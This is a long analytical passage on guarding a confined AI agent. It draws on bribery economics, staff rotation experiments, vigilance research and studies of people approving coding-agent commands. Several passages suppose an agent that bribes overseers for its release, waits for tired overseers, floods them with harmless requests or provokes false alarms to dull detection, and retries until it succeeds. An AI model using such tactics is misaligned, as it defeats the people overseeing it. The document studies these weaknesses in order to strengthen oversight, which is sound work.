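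Extra guards can weaken security in other ways. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gives three reasons why more nuclear security forces may produce less security: guards can fail together, they can leave the work to one another, and managers who feel well protected can take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of these reasons.

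### Paying for reports

Becker and Stigler also proposed letting private enforcers catch offenders and keep the fines. An enforcer who can collect the whole fine has no reason to settle for a smaller bribe. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that this would produce too much enforcement. A government can set a high fine and spend less on detection, but private enforcers who kept that fine would spend more on pursuing each offender and so catch a larger share of them. They suspected that the existing mix of public and private enforcement was already close to the best one. They also noted that England had relied on bounties for centuries and gradually gave them up in the nineteenth century.

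A prison or laboratory could reward overseers who report an attempted bribe. This looks cheaper than a wage premium, because the employer pays only when somebody reports an offer. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a large enough reward removes the temptation to take bribes. But it also gives enforcers a reason to frame innocent people and lets them extort more money for not doing so.

Bribery and extortion both weaken deterrence. In one example without corruption, the threat of punishment deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from an offence. With bribery and extortion, and no measures against either, it deters only those who would gain less than $539. This is partly because offenders pay bribes of $7,000 instead of the $10,000 fine, and partly because innocent people also risk having to pay, so people save less by obeying the law.

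If an agent's release is worth $10 million, the reward for reporting a bribe offer would have to be roughly that large, and an overseer could earn it by inventing an offer or encouraging the agent to make one. Recording conversations would make offers harder to invent, but an overseer who could speak to the agent off the record could still hint that an offer would be welcome.

### Honesty that is not for sale

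None of these calculations gives overseers a conscience, and most people have one. Ortner and Chassang allow for it by giving each monitor a private cost of lying. If that cost is η, the no-bribe condition becomes

q(w − v) ≥ (1 − q)b − η.

With a $50,000 bribe and a 10% chance of detection, an overseer needs no premium if betraying the job would feel as bad as losing $45,000. Many people probably meet that standard. For a $10 million bribe at the same detection rate, the threshold is $9 million, and it is much harder to say how many people would meet it or how an employer could identify them.

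Fear of dismissal may also weaken an overseer's existing honesty. *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) found that explicit threats to penalise shirking made both chief executives and students less trustworthy in trust games. UTS's *Honesty may be more efficient than incentives in organisations* (2026) reports a similar argument, that heavy use of incentives can signal distrust, weaken honesty and lead to still more oversight. It favours fixed salaries for jobs that depend on truthfulness. A generous salary with a pension fits this advice better than bounties do, although in Becker and Stigler's model it works through the threat of dismissal.

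Screening recruits for honesty is not enough to prevent bribery in a large workforce. Without a two-person rule, keeping the chance that any of 200 people is corruptible down to 1% would require each person's chance of being corruptible to be no more than about one in 20,000. Background checks cannot establish a probability that low. Bunn and Sagan point out that many insiders who stole from guarded sites showed no sign of untrustworthiness until long after they were hired.

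### Who watches the people who detect bribery

The no-bribe condition takes q as given, but whoever does the detecting can take bribes too. *A study on bribery networks with a focus on harassment bribery* (2022) calls this the recursive problem and traces a model of it to Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992).

The stake needed to deter bribery can grow quickly from one level of supervision to the next. If an inspector catches an overseer with the $50,000 bribe, a report would cost the overseer both the bribe and the $450,000 stake, so the overseer would pay the inspector up to $500,000 to stay silent. If the inspector's superior detects such deals 10% of the time, the inspector needs a stake of $4.5 million, and the superior in turn needs $45 million. Each level multiplies the stake by 1/q. At 90% detection, the stake rises by only 11% a level, from $5,600 to $6,200 to $6,900. The steep growth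 at 10% detection is partly an artefact, since an overseer whose stake is a future pension does not have $500,000 to hand over. Even so, high pay without good detection shifts the temptation to the levels above the overseer.

Officials can also watch each other instead of relying on a chain of supervisors. Olken's lecture includes a model in which the chance of getting caught equals the share of officials who are honest. If the wage premium equals the bribe, taking bribes pays only when more than half of the officials already do. Honest and corrupt groups therefore both tend to stay as they are, and a temporary crackdown can permanently reduce corruption. A temporary lapse could presumably cause a permanent increase.

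*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) contrasts the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guards no more trustworthy than the people they guarded, with Plato, who thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. Hurwicz's own theory, as his son summarised it in MPR News' *Leonid Hurwicz explained* (2007), includes "interveners", people who act altruistically. If there are enough of them at some level of oversight, the regress of guards guarding guards can stop there.

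Honest inspectors need not be a majority of the staff, and the employer need not know who they are, as long as corrupt overseers cannot choose their own inspector. Suppose that inspectors review half of all shifts at random, that their reviews always uncover a bribe, and that 80% of them would report it regardless of what they were offered. Even if the other 20% always accept a bribe to stay silent, the chance q that a bribe is reported is 40%, and a stake of $75,000 is enough to deter a $50,000 bribe. An employer can also test the inspectors occasionally without hiring a permanent layer above them. In Indonesia, Olken sent engineers to assess the same roads as the government auditors and kept the engineers' results from the auditors. The two sets of scores agreed only weakly, but well enough for him to conclude that the auditors were not completely corrupt.

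## Laboratory experiments on attention during long watches

An honest overseer can still miss what the agent does. In the inspection game, λ was the probability that an inspection catches a violation in progress. Psychologists have measured something close to λ since the Second World War, when British airmen on radar patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watches went on. Their performance declined even though, as the US National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out, they had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well.

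### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His test used a blank clock face with a single black pointer that moved 0.3 inch along the circumference every second, but occasionally jumped 0.6 inch instead. For two hours, the observer's only task was to watch the pointer and press a key at each double jump. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review written at Sandia National Laboratories about guards in watchtowers, treats this as the first systematic laboratory research on sustained attention.

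Accounts of the signal rate differ. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both would be right if each half-hour included ten minutes without a signal. At 12 per half-hour, about one movement in 150 required a response.

Detections fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually, a drop psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes Mackworth's attempts to prevent it. Observers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Others did worse overall because they were waiting for a telephone call, but their detections rose sharply when they were called after an hour and encouraged to try harder. A further group was told to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display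 supposedly entered a danger zone, but this made no difference.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals. With stationary signals, the decline in detection was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced a larger decline, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. If most of the decline comes in the first half-hour, cutting a shift from eight hours to six will hardly reduce it, although it may help with sleepiness. Teichner also complained that none of the studies met reasonable standards, partly because few experimenters had measured how well people could see the signal before the watch began.

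### Failing to see and declining to report

A falling detection rate can mean that observers have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or that they see as well as before but want stronger evidence before they press the key. Researchers can separate these explanations with signal detection theory, by counting false alarms as well as hits.

The theory assumes that every event leaves an impression of some strength. Harmless events leave weaker impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, like two bell curves side by side. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point above which the observer reports a signal, measured from midway between the two centres. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, then

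d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2.

Suppose an observer starts the watch by catching 85% of signals and raising false alarms on 5% of harmless events. The table shows two ways the hit rate could then fall to 75%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, mostly more cautious | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 0.60 |
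| Later, less able to tell the difference | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |

Hits alone do not distinguish the last two rows. In the middle row, the observer can tell signals from noise nearly as well as before, but the criterion for reporting a signal has doubled.

Growing caution can be a sensible response to experience. People often begin a watch expecting too many signals, and as they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer. An observer who wants to minimise the cost of errors should report an event when the evidence favours "signal" over "harmless" by a ratio of at least

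[(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where p is the proportion of events that are signals. For a factory inspector whose false alarms cost as much as misses, a p of one in 10,000 calls for odds of about 10,000 to 1. But if a miss costs a million times as much as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to about 1 to 100, and the overseer should raise the alarm even at something that looks much more like a harmless event. Caution that suits the factory is therefore a serious mistake beside a dangerous agent. An overseer may drift into it anyway, since colleagues complain about every false alarm and real attempts almost never come.

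Researchers have disagreed about which of the two changes explains the vigilance decrement since 1963, when one team found only a shift in the criterion and another found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the debate through 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement*. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in the great majority. The average effect was 0.71, on a scale set by the random variation within each study.

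False alarms are so rare in these experiments that the apparent loss of sensitivity may be partly an artefact. Suppose an observer raises a false alarm on one in every 200 harmless events and then becomes more cautious, so that hits drop from 85% to 75% with no change in sensitivity. False alarms should drop to about one in 600. A short experiment has too few events to show that drop, so the rate still appears to be one in 200, and d′, the measure of sensitivity, appears to fall by 0.36. *Beyond detection rate* describes this floor effect as a major limitation of current research.

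Thomson and colleagues asked people to press a key when a word named a four-legged animal. For some participants, the other words included animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the real targets with responses to these lures, they still found growing caution but no loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence and that rejecting sensitivity loss altogether is unwarranted.

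Newer analyses add lapses, moments when the observer does not respond to anything, however obvious. An observer who daydreams for part of the watch produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, a pattern easily mistaken for caution. One analysis that separated all three found that each contributed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies with the same method confirmed only caution and lapses. Those two now have the firmest support, and they call for different remedies. An employer can reduce caution by making clear that false alarms carry no penalty, but this does not reduce lapses.

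### Rare targets

The clock's double jump is over in a second, whereas someone who reviews a queue of requests or X-ray images can look at each for as long as necessary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes this difference between vigilance and search. Even with the extra time, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in experiments Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching artificial baggage images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

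Fleck and Mitroff replied in 2007 that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. A person who answers "nothing there" dozens of times in a row begins to press the key before finishing the search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that the effect shrank when Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last response. This suggests that a delay of a few seconds between approval and action, with a button to cancel, would be an inexpensive safeguard for an overseer who approves an agent's actions.

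Hasty key presses do not explain every miss. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, and a cancel button cannot help someone who never noticed the target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for rare targets as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners.

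A confined agent that seldom misbehaves creates the same conditions for its overseers. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, harmful requests are a hundred times rarer than targets were at their rarest in the baggage experiment. The experiment can't be used to predict a precise miss rate at that frequency, but there is little reason to expect a rate below 30% if the harmful requests are as hard to spot as the targets were.

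### Exhaustion or boredom

Resource theory holds that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it, so performance falls until the observer rests. In 2014, See wrote that this theory had the broadest support. The rival view is that people disengage because a watch offers too little stimulation. The two theories suggest different remedies.

| Remedy | If observers are exhausted | If observers are understimulated |
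|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Rest restores performance; a change of task helps less | Any interruption helps, even without rest |
| Pay | Raises performance throughout but does not stop the decline | Stops the decline if it keeps people interested |
| Feedback | Same as pay | Slows or stops the decline |
| Planted test signals | Add work, so the decline continues | Give people something to find, so the decline slows |

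Mackworth's break fits both columns, but the telephone call is harder to explain with resource theory. Those observers had watched for an hour without rest, and a short message improved their performance at once. A defender of the theory could answer that the call made them draw on a reserve for a while. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes a stricter test. Resource theory can explain why feedback improves performance throughout a watch, since people may commit more of their capacity, but it cannot easily explain feedback that flattens the decline without any rest. The study found that feedback reduced the decline, to an extent that depended on people's cognitive ability.

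That counts against exhaustion as the whole explanation, but boredom is not the whole explanation either. If monotony were the only problem, a faster stream of events should help, yet observers generally do worse when harmless events come more quickly. Klein and Feltmate conclude that several causes operate at once and that their mix varies with the task. Breaks make sense under both theories, so an institution can schedule them before the question is settled.

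### How well the remedies work

There is strong evidence that breaks help, but Mackworth's schedule is expensive. If two overseers alternate every half-hour, a post that needed 5.2 people needs 10.4, and the yearly cost rises from about $1 million to $2 million unless the person off watch can do other useful work. Shorter pauses may be enough. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses. These pauses would take up less than a tenth of the watch, though someone else would have to cover them.

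Clearer signals help as well. In one experiment, whose results See reproduces, observers detected 40.5% of signals they could only see, 53.4% of those they could only hear, and 60.0% of those they could both see and hear. False alarms stayed at around 5%, so sensitivity improved. Making an agent's forbidden actions easy to see and hear may therefore help more than telling supervisors to concentrate.

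The effect of pay is less certain. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. But *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, a review, reports that incentives are especially effective only if people are reminded of them during the task. A large annual salary may deter bribery, but this finding gives little reason to expect that it will also keep someone attentive at four in the morning.

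Experimenters can give feedback because they know when each signal appeared, but an overseer who misses a real attempt may never find out. Planted test signals solve this, because the employer knows where they are, and they also make signals less rare. However, making signals much more common takes many tests. If real attempts are negligibly rare and the employer plants one test for every 99 ordinary requests, the overseer works at a prevalence of 1%, at which the searchers in 2005 missed 30% of targets. Raising the prevalence to 10% takes one test for every nine ordinary requests, which adds 11% to the workload. Raising it to 50% would double the workload.

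Results with planted signals are mixed. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only one increased detection. It inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. False alarms also rose, which suggests that the bursts mainly made people less cautious. When supervising a dangerous agent, the extra detections may justify the extra false alarms if someone has time to investigate them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also examines planted targets and describes the effect as stubborn. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

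The evidence on second readers is inconsistent. Pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers in a laboratory mammogram task, but working in pairs was among the remedies that failed for Wolfe and colleagues. If two people each miss 30% of targets independently, both will miss only 9%. Their errors are unlikely to be independent when the same target is hard for everyone to see, or when each relies on the other to look properly. A less innocent kind of common-cause failure weakens the two-person rule against bribery.

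Training may make the benefit of frequent signals last. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who practised with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare. In another experiment it describes, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic, and performance stayed steady throughout the watch. Detection only becomes automatic if the signal looks much the same each time, and an agent trying to escape has good reason to vary its behaviour.

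### From the laboratory to a guard post

According to See, more realistic displays have so far produced no significant departures from the findings of these older experiments, which are often criticized because a jumping pointer looks nothing like a guard's job. In one study, 42 professional camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the last. In another, researchers inserted simulated aircraft into the live display that North American air defence staff were monitoring. Detection did not fall with time overall, but it did fall on the midnight shift. The study cannot show how the staff would have performed without these planted test signals.

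Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, listed 18 features of the classic experiments and found that driving tasks in vigilance research shared only 36% of them on average. Supervising an AI agent may differ just as much from those experiments. An overseer who reads and judges requests has more to do than someone watching a pointer, and approval fatigue may develop differently from the vigilance decrement.

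The experiments are also too short. Most last a few hours, and participants get little practice beforehand. One simulated sea voyage lasted eight days, with ship's officers working four hours on and eight off, and they had slower reactions and more lapses at the end of each watch than at the beginning. But sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant, according to See. Teichner suspected, from experience as a subject, that motivation drops with each session. Laboratory participants also have to sit through the watch, while an unsupervised guard can skip part of the job, as officers at Clinton prison did with night counts.

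The most important difference between the clock experiment and supervising a confined agent is who controls the timing. The experimenter fixes the times of the signals in advance, so they fall on attentive and inattentive moments alike. An agent may wait for a tired overseer, so the average detection rate overstates the protection. The agent may also control the number of harmless requests, and could lower detection by sending them faster. It could also provoke false alarms to make the overseer more reluctant to raise another. Tests of baggage screeners at Newark airport in 2006 were closer to this case in one respect, because the undercover testers deliberately hid their weapons, including under water bottles and beneath a leg bandage. They got through in 20 of 22 attempts.

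On the other hand, an agent on an isolated machine may not know whether its supervisors are paying attention, and it may lose something if an attempt fails. In these experiments, catching one double jump could not deter the next.

A large risk would remain even without the vigilance decrement. An observer who stays at the opening level of the worked example still misses 15% of signals. If an agent can make ten attempts, each producing one such signal, and loses nothing when an attempt fails, there is an 80% chance that at least one goes unnoticed. If detection drops to 75%, the chance is 94%. Breaks and telephone calls can bring the risk back toward 80%, but getting far below that requires signals that are much harder to miss, or a barrier that does not depend on anyone noticing them.

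## Laboratory experiments on bribery and staff rotation

Breaks and clearer signals do not help when an overseer has agreed to ignore misconduct. Because real bribery is hidden, economists study it with games in which one volunteer can pay another for a favour that harms other people.

### The bribery game

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, paired volunteers at the University of Bonn, most of them students. One played a firm that wants a favour and the other a public official who can grant it. In custody, the confined agent would be in the firm's position and the overseer in the official's. The instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribery. Each pair played 30 rounds for a fictitious currency, the taler. A round goes as follows:

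1. The firm offers the official a bribe of up to nine talers, or nothing. Making an offer costs two talers, even if the official refuses it.
2. The official accepts or refuses. The experimenter triples an accepted bribe, on the theory that money means more to an official than to a large firm.
3. In the version with penalties, each accepted bribe carries a 0.3% chance of discovery, in which case both players lose all their winnings and drop out.
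4. The official makes either an honest decision, which is slightly better for the official, or a harmful one, which is much better for the firm. The harmful decision takes three talers from each of the other 16 people in the session.

| Outcome of a round, in talers | Firm | Official | Each of the 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6 refused, honest decision | 34 | 36 | 0 |
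| Bribe of 6 accepted, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6 accepted, harmful decision | 48 | 48 | −3 |

If the firm pays a bribe of six talers and the official then makes the harmful decision, the two together earn 24 talers more than they would by being honest, and everyone else loses 48. But the firm gains only if the official makes that decision. Nothing compels the official to do so, and once the official has the money, the honest decision pays the official six talers more.

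An official therefore has a selfish reason to help only if helping now brings another bribe later. Round 30 is the last, so a selfish official would take the money and decide honestly, and a firm that foresaw this would offer nothing. Nothing done in round 29 can then affect round 30, so the same reasoning applies to round 29, and so on back to the first round. If all players were selfish and reasoned this way, there would be no bribes.

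Bribery was common. Without penalties, officials made the harmful decision in about 65% of rounds, and the average offer was about 4.5 talers. These figures were almost the same when the harmful decision cost the other participants nothing, so concern for the victims seems to have had little influence. Offers and harmful decisions dropped in the last few rounds, which suggests that the prospect of further dealings had helped sustain the bribery.

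Penalties deterred bribery more than their effect on average winnings can explain. They reduced the average offer to 2.93 talers and harmful decisions to about 43% of rounds. Accepting thirty bribes carried a total risk of 8.6% of being discovered and losing everything, and a player who cared only about average winnings would accept that risk for a gain of 9.4%. Exchanging a bribe of six for the harmful decision in every round would have raised winnings by at least a third. Most players also underestimated how the risk adds up over many rounds. The deterrent effect of such a small risk is mildly encouraging for employers who rely on the threat of dismissal.

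### Reshuffling the pairs

In 1998 the German government ordered regular staff rotation in federal posts that are vulnerable to corruption. Abbink (1999) tested the idea in *Staff Rotation*, using the penalty version of the game. Fifty-four new participants played 30 rounds, and the computer paired each firm with a randomly chosen official in every round. Abbink compared them with the 36 people who had played the same version in fixed pairs a few months earlier.

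With staff rotation, the average bribe offered fell from 2.93 to 1.65 talers (44%), and the share of rounds with a harmful decision fell from 43.3% to 14.3% (67%). Officials refused bribes about as often as before, but did less in return for the ones they accepted. Firms also seem to have become discouraged. Of the 18 firms Abbink could compare, 16 offered more after a harmful decision than after an honest one, even though they did not know which official they would meet next. An overseer who gives an agent nothing for its bribe may therefore also discourage it from bribing the overseer on the next shift.

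Rotation looks less effective if one harmful decision is enough to cause a disaster. Of the 27 firms in the reshuffled sessions, 18 obtained at least one harmful decision, compared with 16 of the 18 firms in fixed pairs. Rotation cut the frequency of harmful decisions by two thirds, but it cut the share of firms that ever obtained one by only a quarter. The comparison with a confined agent is rough, since these firms wanted as many favours as possible and the agent may need only one.

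In practice, staff are also rotated much less often than in experiments that reshuffle every round. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* (Bergin, 2023), a review of the evidence for customs services, reports that five years is the most common interval in European Union countries. In the experimental versions without penalties, bribery rose for about ten rounds and then levelled off. An overseer who works 1,700 hours a year does about 106 eight-hour shifts in six months, so if a corrupt understanding takes ten dealings to form, even a six-month rotation comes too late to prevent it. The four powers that guarded Spandau prison in Berlin took monthly turns, which is still slow by this standard.

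However, an institution can break up repeated dealings without moving people between posts. Bergin also describes random shifts and schedules that leave open which official will inspect which shipment. These schedules are close to Abbink's design. A company with a confined AI system could similarly send each request to a randomly chosen overseer and withhold the overseer's name. This would cost far less than training new staff every six months, although it would still put the agent in contact with more people it might corrupt.

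### Bribers who keep offering

In later experiments, rotation consistently changed how officials behaved, but the results for the people offering bribes differed between studies. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, compared fixed and changing pairs in both countries. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe.

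| Experiment | Effect of rotation on bribers | Effect of rotation on officials |
|---|---|---|
| Abbink | Smaller bribes on average | Refused as often, returned the favour less |
| Bühren, Germany | Fewer and smaller bribes | Returned the favour less |
| Bühren, China | No significant change | Returned the favour less |
| Fisar and colleagues | As many firms offered bribes | Accepted fewer bribes, made fewer harmful decisions |

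Officials may have refused more bribes in the last experiment because accepting one committed them to returning the favour. In Abbink's game, by contrast, an official could take the money and do nothing for it.

Firms kept offering bribes even though officials rarely accepted them. Fisar and colleagues explain this with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially mistakes that lose them little money. If people lose little when a bribe is refused, many will keep offering bribes even when doing so is unprofitable.

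A confined agent may have even less to lose from a refusal. Suppose that rotation reduces the chance that any one offer succeeds from 10% to 3%. The chance of at least one success in ten offers then falls from 65% to 26%, but an agent that makes 35 offers is back at about 65%. What matters then is whether overseers report the offers they refuse. If each offer succeeds with probability s, leads with probability r to a report that ends all further attempts, and otherwise changes nothing, the agent eventually succeeds with probability

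s / (s + r).

With no reports, the agent is certain to succeed if it can keep making offers forever. If 30% of offers lead to a report, its chance of success is 25% without rotation and 9% with it. Rotation therefore works much better with reporting than alone. Nugroho tested a related combination in a laboratory experiment and concluded that random pairing with punishment can reduce both bribes and the favours officials give in return.

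### A monitor who may report

In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues studied how strongly the risk of being reported deters people from offering bribes. They used an online game with 2,506 participants from Britain, the United States, Germany, China, Bangladesh, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda. An investor could bribe a public servant at the expense of a third person. In some games, a monitor could report the investor. To do so, the monitor gave up five of 35 points, and the report had a 50% chance of success, in which case the investor lost 20 points. A selfish monitor would never report, so in theory adding a monitor should have made no difference.

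Among the 301 investors in Britain, the United States, Germany and China, those with a monitor present were about 10 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe. Investors who expected a report were about 20 points less likely to offer a bribe. After allowing for this belief, the researchers found no further effect of the monitor's presence.

The fine was larger than anything an investor could gain from a bribe, but investors could still profit on average because the monitor might not report the bribe and half of all reports failed. If the public servant accepted a bribe of ten points, the investor gained five. A report reduced the investor's earnings by ten points on average, so the investor would expect to lose only if the chance of a report was above one half. With a bribe of five points, the investor would break even on average even if the monitor was certain to report it. These averages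 don't account for the dislike some investors may have had of risk or of being reported.

Alysandratos and colleagues compare reporting between groups of monitors but give no overall rate, so the results do not show how real the threat of being reported was. Investors thought German monitors were the most likely to report, but the Germans did not differ significantly from American or Chinese monitors. British monitors were about 15 percentage points less likely to report than American ones, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Monitors were also five to seven percentage points less likely to report an investor from their own country. An overseer who comes to identify with the agent might be similarly lenient.

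Investors made their choices without learning what the monitors did, so they could not discover from experience whether they had overestimated the risk of being reported. A confined agent that makes many small attempts at bribery would find out how often overseers report them. Also, only the investor paid the fine, while the public servant kept the bribe. So we can infer little from the experiment about an agent with nothing to lose, or about whether a monitor would make an overseer more honest.

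A monitor in this game can report a bribe but has no share in it, whereas the second overseer under a two-person rule helps make the decision and may join in the corruption. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that groups in China and Germany were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering bribes and when receiving them. This is a reason to give the second overseer a separate duty to report, and perhaps to keep the two overseers apart.

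### Small bribes and one large offer

All of these games are very mild compared with guarding something dangerous. At the exchange rate in Abbink's rotation sessions, three German marks per 100 talers, the favour each firm was trying to buy was worth about 30 euro cents, and the largest bribe allowed cost the firm about 14 cents. Participants earned about €18 on average for an hour and a half, and if a bribe was discovered they lost that evening's winnings, not a career or a pension. They sat in separate cubicles and finished a round in about two minutes, so nobody could befriend an official over several months or threaten an official's family. Nor could a firm blackmail an official who had taken its money, although a real guard may face that danger after accepting a small payment, even if he does nothing for it.

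The neutral instructions may make people look more corruptible than they are. Hennig-Schmidt and Geng (2014) ran a bribery game in China with and without instructions that presented the payments as corruption. With those instructions, officials accepted fewer bribes, but firms offered as many as before. Overseers know what they are guarding and what a bribe is for, so they might refuse bribes more often than the students in Bonn did, but this knowledge would give an agent no reason to stop offering them.

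Bergin found that support for staff rotation comes almost entirely from economic models and laboratory experiments, and warned that unfair or careless rotation can increase corruption. One exception comes from Moldova, where the customs service moved 80% of the staff at its office in the city of Cahul in 2002. It then reported collecting more revenue there in one week than in the previous month. But this report comes from the service that introduced the policy and covers only one week, when new staff may have been on their best behaviour.

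Still, the experiments support rotation fairly well as a defense against corruption that depends on repeated dealings. Suppose a prisoner pays a guard $1,000 a month to ignore a smuggled phone. The arrangement is worth $240,000 before discounting to a guard who expects to stay for twenty years, but $6,000 to one who will move after six months. The prisoner would also have to find a new accomplice twice a year and risk being reported each time.

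An agent that offers an overseer $10 million for its release needs to make only one deal. The overseer does not expect a second bribe, so rotation does not make the offer less attractive. Rotation might still leave the agent too little time to work out whom to approach, or to convince an overseer that it will pay. Firms in these games could not make such a large offer, because the rules capped every bribe at a few cents. Abbink mentions a real example of bribery without a long relationship, in which cities bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the Games but had no further dealings with them after the vote.

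## Studies of people approving the actions of AI agents

An agent does not need to bribe an overseer who approves its requests without reading them. Researchers can study this habit directly because many programmers now supervise AI agents by answering approval prompts.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. At an approval prompt, the agent pauses and shows its next command, and the user allows or refuses it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, pauses in Manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The company with the confined AI system supervises it in much the same way, except that most programmers also want the agent to finish their work.

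Approval prompts can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Prompts are also frequent enough to cause approval fatigue. This differs from the vigilance decrement because an agent at a prompt waits until somebody presses a key, whereas an observer who daydreams in front of Mackworth's clock misses the signal. The danger therefore comes from the habit of pressing "allow", not from inattention alone.

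### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

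The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated checker, a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The checker stopped 89% of them.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the checker blocked but 5% of the 116 it missed, so some commands may have been hard for both to recognise. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116.

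Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report randomizing session length or the command's position. If hasty testers click through more prompts, they would make up a larger share of the group with 50 or more, and that group's rate would be lower even if nobody had tired.

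Fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands almost from the start. If they had kept stopping 17% of them, as they did early on, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. They may already have had the habit of approving commands, or they may not have cared, since the projects were not their own and they had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. People supervising an agent they feared would probably do better. But these were professional testers who knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

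Anthropic published the results in the article announcing that the checker would become the default for most paying users, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the checker let 11% of the commands through.

### Experiments in which people refused more

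Other experimenters have found much higher refusal rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused these seven 59.6% of the time. The rate would have been 68% without the mildest of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 people allowed.

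Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

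- With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the command, they approved 43%.
- With the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well, they approved 33%.
- With the same facts arranged around a single statement of the consequences, they approved 24%.

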